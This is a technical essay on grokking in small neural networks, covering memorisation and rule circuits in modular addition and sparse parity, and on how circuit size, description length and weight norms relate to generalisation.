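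The four other networks gave the same results with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Retraining the network therefore produces the same algorithm with different weights. Some of the network remains unexplained, including the 79 neurons that no single frequency fits well. In a later review posted under Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an earlier write-up of the work, Nanda conceded that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

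### The rule grows before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies of the finished network, then looked for them in earlier snapshots using two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it is low if the rule works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network can answer those pairs without the rule. These measures divide training into three phases.

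- *Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.* Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits its examples without using the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.* Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, though the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The network's answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the rule. The sum of squared weights falls steadily.
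- *Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.* Restricted loss continues to fall, test loss suddenly drops, and the sum of squared weights drops sharply.

So test accuracy jumps thousands of epochs after the rule starts to form. In between, the memorised component adds large, meaningless amounts to the logits of pairs outside the training set. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, describes this as noise that hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. Consistent with this, restricting a partly trained network to the key frequencies raises its accuracy before the intact network improves.

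The fall in squared weights fits the idea that weight decay drives the change, since the rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation, but this is only a correlation within a training run. The measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on frequencies read from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Excluded loss also assumes that memorised answers are spread so thinly over all frequencies that deleting five barely affects them.

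### Memorisation as a remainder

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the algorithm behind memorisation, so they measure the memorising circuit by subtraction. They list the network's 1.44 million logits as one long vector Z. For each frequency k from 1 to 56 (the rest only repeat these), the rotation method would produce a vector whose entries are cos(w(a+b−c)). Let Ẑₖ be that vector scaled to length 1. These 56 vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the part of Z that lies along them is

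Z_trig = Σₖ (Z · Ẑₖ) Ẑₖ

and everything else counts as memorisation:

Z_mem = Z − Z_trig

Varma and colleagues list several flaws in this measure. On the training pairs, both circuits give the right answer a high logit, so their outputs overlap and the projection counts some of the memorising circuit's output as the rule's. In networks that ended up generalising only partly, the remainder gave the right answers to training pairs large negative logits, which makes no sense for a circuit that stores those answers. Their summary of each circuit's strength also uses only the right answer's logit, but the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

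The subtraction also assumes that only the rotation rule and memorisation matter. Varma and colleagues note that there are at least two kinds of memorisation, one that treats mirror-image pairs alike and one that does not, and the remainder does not distinguish them. There may also be no discrete memorising mechanism to find. Nanda guessed, in a comment under the earlier post, that the network instead fits a messy curve that passes approximately through all its training examples.

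The contents of the remainder also depend on subtracting the right waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how this can go wrong, using a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. Earlier analyses of multiplication had found all frequencies in the weights and concluded that networks use a less interpretable method than for addition. But modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clean frequencies appear, showing that the network adds exponents by rotation. The projection used for addition would have classed much of this rule as memorisation.

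### Clocks and pizzas

Different networks can also learn different rules for addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention so that every token always received the same weight and the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to add, but they used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the "pizza". They call the rotation method the "clock".

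A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of a and b lies inside the circle, at a distance |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The line has half the angle of the sum, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both problems. They ignore the side, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which doubles the angle. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The resulting logits are

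clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes a pizza circuit weak for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the embedding to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular values of a−b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. A standard transformer got 100% right with three circles. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

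Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between fixed and fully learned. The networks changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks did so only with more of the learned attention. Many networks fit neither type. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles by a strict criterion, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. In others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these shapes for later work.

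Pizza circuits cause another problem for measuring memorisation by subtraction. On average over all pairs, the extra factor leaves about 81% of a pizza circuit's squared logits in the 56 clock directions. The other 19% would count as memorisation, even though it comes from a circuit that generalises.

### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers argue that clocks and pizzas are less different than they look. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, they examined the inputs, before the ReLU, to all the neurons that use it, over every pair of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc of a pizza rather than the thin circle that a true clock would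 have produced.

They explain this with a simple model of a neuron, whose input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are phases, or starting angles. They prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons together trace the disc, and if the phases are independent, they trace a torus (the surface of a ring). In neither case can they trace a clock's circle. The torus appeared in plain networks that receive the two numbers side by side.

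This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in the same way, but they can still differ afterwards. Zhong and colleagues found that the right answer's logit depended strongly on a−b in the fixed-attention network and much less in the standard one. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, clock waves explained 95% of the logits' variance, more than the 81% that a pure pizza circuit would allow. Nanda and colleagues fitted their quadratic formulas to neurons' outputs rather than inputs, and a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves produces product terms, so the formulas don't necessarily contradict the simple neuron model.

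In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe a more general method that covers clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine it modulo 91. No frequency divides 113 exactly, so each one only narrows the answer to a set of near-equivalents. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 37, 45, 29, 53 and a few others. Frequency 35 then eliminates 45 and 29, and frequency 52 lowers the score of 53.

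They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for a modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies suffice for a lead of 0.6. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern across a wide range of moduli. A single frequency can also work, but it is a poor solution because its lead is tiny, and they rarely saw networks learn it.

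Circuits that implement the same abstract rule may still differ in norm, so the comparison with memorisation depends more on how many frequencies a network uses and how it combines them than on what the circuit is called.

### Sparse parity

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied the idea of two competing circuits on a task other than addition, called sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network isn't told which three. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, was trained on 1,000 examples, and showed grokking.

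At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The number of neurons left measured how many the network was using. This number was large before generalisation and fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

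Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network can compute their product with eight neurons that each detect one combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They suspect that the trained networks use one of these two designs, but they inferred this only from the circuits' sizes and did not trace the weights as Nanda and colleagues did. A four-neuron design also exists, but none of the five runs found it, so weight decay led to a small circuit but not the smallest possible one.

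The competition is directly visible in the norms of individual neurons. Until shortly before the jump, neurons in the final subnetwork had about the same average norm as the rest. Then their norms grew rapidly while those of the others shrank, and the subnetwork alone soon reproduced the whole network's predictions. Because the two circuits occupy mostly separate neurons, one can sum the squared weights of each circuit separately.

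Merrill and colleagues doubt that the early, dense network only memorises. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment on addition, in which mirror-image pairs accounted for the accuracy before the jump. The same was probably true in Manir and Rupa's baseline run.

### A rule underneath memorised noise

In the addition task, the two circuits are much harder to separate. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made a network need both at once. They trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs of numbers modulo 113 and gave some of the training pairs random wrong answers. No rule can fit the random answers, so a network must memorise them to reach 100% training accuracy. With 80% of the labels wrong, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training pairs still follow the rule, but the errors have no common pattern.

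Liu and Lu used frequency to separate the addition rule from the label noise in a network's weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the possible answers. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the answer weights. They built one network from the waves at that frequency in all three lists, and a second from everything else. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the first network was almost perfect on held-back pairs, while the intact network's answers were heavily corrupted. The second network kept most of the ability to reproduce the wrong labels and contributed little to generalisation.

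The rule was already in the weights before the filter was applied. The filter forces every neuron into the shape that the rule requires, but it does not change the phases, and a collection of waves computes the sum correctly only if their phases match. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron's two input waves have random phases and its output wave has their sum as its phase, a ReLU network adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result that also covers square waves. In the trained networks of Liu and Lu, the output phase was close to the sum of the input phases, though less so with more noise.

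The method worked less well on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the transformer's output weights raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the circuits by neuron, as one can in sparse parity, by keeping only the most periodic or the strongest neurons. This helped, but far less than filtering every neuron by frequency. The rule and the noise share neurons, and even a single weight is the sum of a part that belongs to the dominant wave and a remainder.

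The norms of two circuits can be separated even when the circuits share weights. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so the cross term from the previous section is zero, and apart from the biases the squared norm splits exactly between the dominant waves and the rest. The logits do not split this way, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. Liu and Lu point out that the outputs of their two networks do not add up to the output of the original. The filter can therefore measure how much of the squared norm belongs to each part, but not how much each part contributes to a logit.

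## Ways of measuring how complex a circuit is

The rule for addition modulo 113 seems simpler than a list of all 12,769 answers. How much simpler depends on whether we count logic gates, connections or bits, and for some functions these counts differ enormously.

A circuit can also be more complex than the function it computes. The complexity of a function is that of the simplest circuit that computes it, whether or not anybody has found that circuit. A trained network may use a much more complex one. For example, four neurons are enough to compute sparse parity, but the networks that Merrill and colleagues trained ended up with six or eight.

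### Gates

The oldest measure is the number of gates in the smallest Boolean circuit that computes the function. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) follows the convention that each AND or OR gate takes two inputs, NOT gates aren't counted, and a gate's output can feed any number of later gates. XOR then needs three gates, because it equals (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). If the convention allows any two-input gate, XOR needs one. The choice between these conventions changes a circuit's size by at most a factor of three.

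Depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The parity of n bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, needs n − 1 XOR gates. For 40 bits, the 39 gates can form a chain of depth 39 or a tree of depth 6. Depth matters for neural networks because a network with few layers cannot carry out a long chain of steps.

Addition modulo 113 has a small circuit. If each number is written with seven bits and any two-input gate is allowed, adding the numbers takes 32 gates. Subtracting 113 and checking whether the result is negative takes at most 16 more, and choosing between the sum and the difference takes 21. The function's complexity is therefore at most 69 gates.

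A bigger change in which gates are allowed can matter more. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that a circuit made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Nobody has proved the same bound for Boolean circuits.

### Most functions need enormous circuits

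In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that small circuits are rare. A function of n bits has a truth table with 2^n rows, each of which can hold 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. In a circuit of s gates, each gate is one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from at most n + s signals. There are therefore at most

(16 (n + s)²)^s

circuits. For n = 20 there are 2^1,048,576 functions but fewer than 2^875,000 circuits with 26,214 gates. Each circuit computes only one function, so fewer than one function in 2^173,000 has a circuit that small. In general, almost every function needs a number of gates on the order of 2^n/n.

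The same counting argument applies to tables of the size used in the addition experiments. There are about 2^87,000 ways to fill 12,769 cells with numbers from 0 to 112, and fewer than 2^82,000 circuits of 3,000 gates, so nearly all such tables need more than 3,000 gates. The addition table needs at most 69.

Shannon's argument does not identify any particular function that needs a large circuit, and finding one has proved very hard. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) cites earlier lower bounds of about 3.1n and 5n gates, under different conventions, for specific functions of n input bits. In November 2026 an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication turned out to imply the first bound for a specific function that grows faster than linearly in n. The function is element distinctness, which tests whether all the items in a list are different. According to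 Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the outside researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the implication. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked translation to ordinary Boolean circuits. For a list that takes n bits, the circuit needs at least a constant times n(log n)^η gates, for some η above zero that nobody has calculated.

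The smallest known circuit can also be much larger than the smallest possible one. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.371 in August 2026, after decades of small improvements, and fell to 2.25 in October. So for most functions of interest, researchers know a circuit that works but have only a weak idea of how much smaller another might be.

### Terms in an OR of ANDs

Another measure of a function's complexity is the fewest terms needed to write it in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of some inputs or their negations. XOR, for example, is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂), which has two terms.

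Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, used DNF length to study simplified networks with discrete weights, whose architectures correspond one to one with DNF formulas. These networks could learn functions with short formulas but not those with long ones.

A short DNF formula guarantees a small circuit, since t terms on n bits take at most tn − 1 gates. But a small circuit does not guarantee a short DNF formula, and parity is the standard example. Suppose a term in a DNF for parity leaves out one of the bits. For any input that makes the term true, flipping the missing bit changes the parity but leaves the term true, so the formula is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every term must therefore include all n bits, so each is true for exactly one input. Half of the 2^n inputs have odd parity, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) terms. For 40 bits, that is about 550 billion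 terms, while a circuit can compute the same function with 39 XOR gates.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

Parity is also hard to learn by gradient descent, even though a small circuit can compute it. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. Under squared loss, the gradient for a weight depends on the target only through the average of target × g, where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. If every input is equally likely, the 2^n possible parities are uncorrelated, and the squares of this average for all 2^n targets add up to the average of g². The square for a typical target is therefore at most about the average of g² divided by 2^n, so when n is large, the gradient barely depends on which subset is the target.

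For n = 40, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about a millionth of the size of g, and detecting it would take on the order of a trillion examples. In sparse parity the subset has only three members, so there are 9,880 possible subsets, and by the same calculation the part that depends on the target is about 1% of the size of g. This is consistent with Merrill and colleagues' finding that networks can learn sparse parity from 1,000 examples.

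The argument applies to an unknown subset of the bits. It doesn't rule out learning a single fixed function, such as the parity of all 40 bits, if the starting weights happen to favour that function. Other methods can find an unknown subset easily, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and 40 independent equations determine the subset. So ordinary training can fail to learn a function even when the function has a tiny circuit and another method can find it easily.

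### Active connections

The number of gates or DNF terms measures the complexity of a function. For a trained network, the nearest equivalent is the number of connections that remain after setting as many weights as possible to zero. This count needs a tolerance for changes in the network's outputs, because with a tolerance of zero, nearly every weight in an ordinary network counts. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2026) considers how many connections a network must keep for its outputs to change by no more than ε.

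The number of connections also depends on how the network lays out its numbers. In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, 433 neurons each follow a single frequency. Each of these neurons reads from and writes to all 128 numbers in a token's list, which makes about 111,000 connections. Rewriting the list so that each wave had its own coordinate could remove many of these connections without changing any answer.

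A count of connections leaves out how precise each weight must be. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove that a network six neurons wide can memorise N yes-or-no labels with a number of parameters that grows only as √N, apart from logarithmic factors, if examples with different labels are not too close together. A million arbitrary labels contain a million bits, so if about a thousand parameters store them, each parameter needs about a thousand bits, far more than the 16 or 32 that computers usually use for a weight.

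A low parameter count is also not reliable evidence that a network has learned a rule. Yu and colleagues show that, for almost any data distribution of the kind they study, some network as compact as these memorises the training data but does not generalise.

### Bits

The description length of a function or network is the number of bits needed to write it in a code fixed in advance. This measure avoids the problem of precision because it counts everything in bits. If the code is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity.

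Storing the table of answers for addition modulo 113 without using any pattern takes about 87,000 bits, or log₂ 113 bits for each answer. Storing a single answer for both a+b and b+a reduces the table to 6,441 entries, or about 44,000 bits. The Python program "lambda a,b:(a+b)%113" computes every answer and is 20 characters long, which is 160 bits at eight bits per character. Almost no other table has a program this short, because there are fewer than 2^161 programs of up to 160 bits and about 2^87,000 possible tables.

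These figures describe the function. Storing the whole table in a network would take between 24,000 and 112,000 parameters at the measured rates of 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter, or at most half of the addition network's parameters. That network's weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, occupy over seven million bits, so the file size is a poor measure of the complexity of either the list or the rule.

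Program length and circuit size differ because a program can repeat its instructions, while a circuit must contain a gate for every step. A small circuit always has a short description. For example, listing the 69 gates of the addition circuit with their inputs takes about 1,200 bits. But a short program can require a huge circuit. For example, a short program can go through all functions of n bits in order, try every circuit with up to 2^n/(2n) gates on each, and stop at the first function that none of them computes. By Shannon's argument, it eventually stops. For n = 20, it finds a function that needs more than 26,214 gates. More generally, Jacot points out that looking for small circuits is a poor substitute for looking for short programs when a program's running time is much greater than its length.

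### The volume around a solution

The local learning coefficient, written λ, comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep the loss near a minimum. For a weight setting at a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore requires about λ more bits of precision.

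With two weights, each between −1 and 1, and the minimum at zero, some simple cases are:

| Loss | V(ε) | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| w₁² w₂² | 4√ε (1 + ln(1/√ε)) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row both weights matter, and each adds 1/2 to λ. In the second row w₂ has no effect and adds nothing to λ. So 2λ is the number of weights that matter in these two rows, but it can't be interpreted that way in the other two.

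The third row behaves like a circuit with a backup, because the loss stays at zero unless both weights are off. Such a circuit has twice as many connections as one without a backup, but its λ is no higher. Selecting for fewer connections would therefore favour removing the backup, but selecting for lower λ would not.

Unlike the complexity of a function, the coefficient λ depends on where the network is in weight space. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂²x and the right answer is always zero. Setting (w₁, w₂) to either (0, 1) or (1, 0) gives the right answer. The loss behaves like w₁² near the first setting, so λ is 1/2, and like w₂⁴ near the second, so λ is 1/4. The coefficient also depends on the data, since a part of the network that no example activates has no effect on the loss.

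### Searching for the smallest circuit

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given table. To be certain that a program is the shortest, one would have to know which shorter programs run forever, and no general method can decide that. Measuring complexity by program length therefore rules out learning by searching for the smallest circuit that fits the data, which would be the obvious approach if small circuits generalise well.

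The search for the smallest circuit is possible in principle, since there are finitely many circuits to try. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) describes the minimum circuit size problem as deciding, given a function's truth table and a number s, whether a circuit of size at most s computes the function. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, so the problem is in NP. But according to Jacot, no known algorithm does much better than trying every circuit. For 69 gates and the 14 input bits of the addition task, there are about 2^1,200 circuits to try.

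Whether the problem is NP-complete has been an open question since the 1970s. If it is, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Jackman still listed the question as unresolved in March 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October 2026 catalogue of AI-generated results, contains dozens of theorems in theoretical computer science, but its index lists none on this problem.

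Partial results point in different directions on whether finding the minimum circuit size is NP-complete. Ilango reduced satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, to minimum circuit size in a setting with a random oracle, an idealised random function that anyone can query. This suggests that the problem is NP-complete. Mazor and Pass showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that approximate versions of the problem are not NP-complete for one strict type of reduction (*Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, 2024).

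Another piece of evidence was Ilango's result, cited in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025), that finding the smallest formula is hard if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. The proof removes the assumption behind Ilango's result, but it does not provide a fast way to find small formulas.

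Even a proof that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete would not settle whether it has a polynomial-time algorithm, because P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that no such algorithm exists would also prove P ≠ NP, so nobody has that proof either.

A learner's task differs slightly because it sees only part of the table and can fill in the rest with any values. More is known about this version, which Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 to be NP-hard under randomised reductions. Yu and colleagues have a similar result for neural networks. With enough data, every sufficiently small network that memorises the training set will generalise, but no polynomial-time method can find such networks unless P = NP. Training by gradient descent must therefore rely on something easier to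 reduce than circuit size, and the main candidate is the size of the weights.

### When fewer bits mean better generalisation

A short description does guarantee good generalisation under certain conditions. Fix a code before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. Draw N training examples independently from the same distribution as the test examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the code that fits all the training examples satisfies

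test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

where L is the length of its codeword in bits.

The proof is short:

1. A function that is wrong on a share r of all inputs gets N independent examples right with probability (1 − r)^N, which is at most exp(−rN).
2. Give each function a failure allowance of δ × 2^(−L). Because no codeword begins another, the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so all the allowances together come to at most δ.
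3. Setting exp(−rN) equal to the allowance and solving for r gives the bound.

For functions that make some training errors, a similar argument gives

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

In the addition task, N is about 3,830. The Python rule with an end marker takes 168 bits, so with δ = 0.01 its error over the whole table is at most 3.2%. The experiment draws its pairs without repetition, which only strengthens this guarantee. A memorised list of the training answers takes log₂ 113 bits per example, so its bound is 473%, however many examples there are. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound does not restrict the list's error. The bound is informative only when L is below about 1.44 bits per example, or 5,500 bits here.

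This condition is hard for an actual network to meet. The description has to cover everything that affects the answers, including any leftover memorisation, and 5,500 bits is only about a fortieth of a bit for each of the addition network's 226,000 parameters. An idealised rotation circuit has a far shorter description, since specifying which five of the 56 frequencies it uses takes only 22 bits. But the guarantee would then apply to the idealised circuit, and to the network only as far as the two give the same answers. A long description is not evidence of poor generalisation, because the bound only sets an upper limit on error.

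### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This difference is negligible for very long objects, but it may be larger than a 160-bit rule. One can even design a language in which a particular random table has a one-bit program and addition requires a long one.

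The bound holds for that strange language too, as long as somebody fixed it before seeing the data. But a random table that happens to have a short codeword will almost never fit the training examples, so the guarantee will almost never apply. The bound is useful when the language gives short codes to the functions people want to learn. The bound does not explain why such a language should exist or why training should favour its short codes.

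This also explains why the bound is consistent with Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn's objection that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. A short codeword helps because few functions can have one, so few wrong functions with short codewords can fit the data by luck. The proof does not require these functions to be simple in any other sense.

One can look for the relevant language for neural networks by drawing their weights at random, without training, and recording which functions they compute. Mingard did this for functions of Boolean inputs and found that the probability of a function f falls with its complexity K(f) at least as fast as 2^(−aK(f)), up to a constant factor. The value of a depended on the spread of the initial weights. It was 1 in one regime and lower in another, which Mingard calls chaotic, where the networks generalised poorly.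 The preference for simple functions therefore depends partly on the architecture and partly on the scale of the initial weights.

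## What the size of the weights says about the size of the circuit

Weight decay lowers the sum of squared weights in small steps, without searching through possible circuits. It can substitute for such a search only if networks with small weights tend to compute functions that have small circuits. Nothing guarantees this in a single layer, where a hundred weights of 0.01 have a far smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. The relationship is different when a signal passes through several layers, because its strength then depends on a product of weights.

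### The cost of a path through several layers

An input influences an output along paths through the network, each of which uses one weight per layer. As long as the ReLUs on a path are active, the path's strength c is the product of its k weights. The average of k positive numbers is never less than the kth root of their product. Applied to the squared weights, this gives

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k² ≥ k |c|^(2/k)

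with equality when all the weights on the path have the same magnitude. So k|c|^(2/k) is the lowest sum of squares that can produce a path of strength c.

An L2 penalty does push training toward that balance. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) replaced every weight of a network with a product of D factors and penalised the squares of the factors. They prove that the factors of each weight have equal magnitudes at every local minimum, and that the minima are the same as those of the original network with a penalty on |w|^(2/D).

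When paths share no weights and their strengths must add up to 1, the exponent determines whether many weak paths have a smaller total weight norm than one strong path.

| Weights per path | One path of strength 1 | Two of strength 1/2 | Ten of strength 1/10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.5 | 27.8 |

Spreading a fixed total strength across more paths lowers the sum of squared weights when each path has one weight, leaves it unchanged when each has two, and raises it when each has three or more. As the number of weights per path, k, grows, |c|^(2/k) approaches 1 for any nonzero strength c, so the sum of squares approaches a count of the weights in use.

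Weight decay can also merge two paths gradually, because every small transfer from the weaker path to the stronger one lowers the penalty. With three weights per path, the penalty is 3.78 for an even split, 3.76 for a split of 0.6 and 0.4, and 3.44 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1.

In a real network, thousands of paths share each weight, so the table is only a guide. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove a similar result for whole ReLU networks. They define a function's representation cost as the lowest weight-decay penalty among L-layer networks of any width that compute it. Multiplying the function by c multiplies this cost by |c|^(2/L), the same exponent as for a single path. If L is above 2 and there are at least two inputs and two outputs, some weighted average of two functions with representation costs of at most 1 has a representation cost above 1. Weight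 decay in deep networks can therefore penalize blending functions, as in the lower rows of the table.

A large norm is poor evidence that a network computes a complex function, because the norm can be far above the minimum needed to compute that function. Ongie and Parhi give the example of a single ReLU neuron, which computes the same function if its input weights are multiplied by any positive number and its output weight is divided by the same number. For a neuron with one input, the input and output weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and 100.01.

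A small norm is better evidence, though the simplicity it indicates may not be a small circuit. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) shows that when a two-layer ReLU network gets extra layers without ReLUs, the L2 penalty favours an inner weight matrix of low rank, meaning one that passes on information about only a few directions in the input. This effect grows with the number of layers. For functions of a single number, the extra layers do not change which function has the smallest penalty.

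A network with low-rank weights can still contain a large circuit. The lookup table in the proof by Zhang and colleagues first projects every example onto a line, so its first weight matrix has rank one, but it still stores an arbitrary answer for every example.

### Small weights as a limit on complexity

The idea that the size of the weights matters more than their number goes back to Peter Bartlett's *For valid generalization …* (1996). Bounds on test error at the time grew with the number of parameters, yet networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. Bartlett considered networks of ℓ layers whose units have bounded outputs, and required the absolute values of each unit's weights to add up to at most A. With m training examples of n numbers each, the test error exceeds the share of training examples that the network fails to get clearly right by at most a term of order

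(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √(log n / m)

where c is a constant and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. The number of hidden units does not appear.

The reason is that a unit with a small total absolute weight is close to a unit with few connections, which the proof shows by sampling. Suppose a unit adds up a million inputs, each between −1 and 1, with weights whose absolute values total A. We draw k of the inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, give each the sign of its weight, and multiply their average by A. The result equals the unit's sum on average, with a mean squared error of at most A²/k. For A = 1, a hundred draws bring the typical error down to 0.1 or less, whether the unit has a thousand inputs or a billion.

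Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay, but weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights over the whole network, while the bound depends on the sum of absolute weights at each unit. The bound also worsens quickly with depth. In a three-layer network, doubling A multiplies the term by 64, so compensating takes 4,096 times as many examples. The bound concerns only error, but since 2025 three theorems have tied the size of the weights directly to the complexity measures of the previous section, each for a different kind of network.

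### Two-layer networks and short formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier et al., 2025) studies the simplest case, a network that takes n bits and has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit's bias is 1 minus its number of positive weights. A hidden unit then outputs 1 if every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0, and otherwise outputs 0, so it computes an AND of some inputs and negated inputs. The output unit takes the OR of the hidden units, which makes the whole network a formula in disjunctive normal form, possibly negated.

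For example, a network for XOR can have one hidden unit with weights (1, −1) and another with weights (−1, 1). The first unit corresponds to "x₁ AND NOT x₂" and the second to "NOT x₁ AND x₂".

Each nonzero weight in the first layer is −1 or 1, so the sum of squares equals the number of nonzero weights, which is the number of times inputs appear in the formula. The lowest first-layer norm for a function is therefore the length of its shortest formula. That length is 4 for XOR, 32 for the parity of four bits, and 448 for the parity of seven bits. The proof takes only a few lines because the network's rules make each nonzero weight correspond to one appearance of an input.

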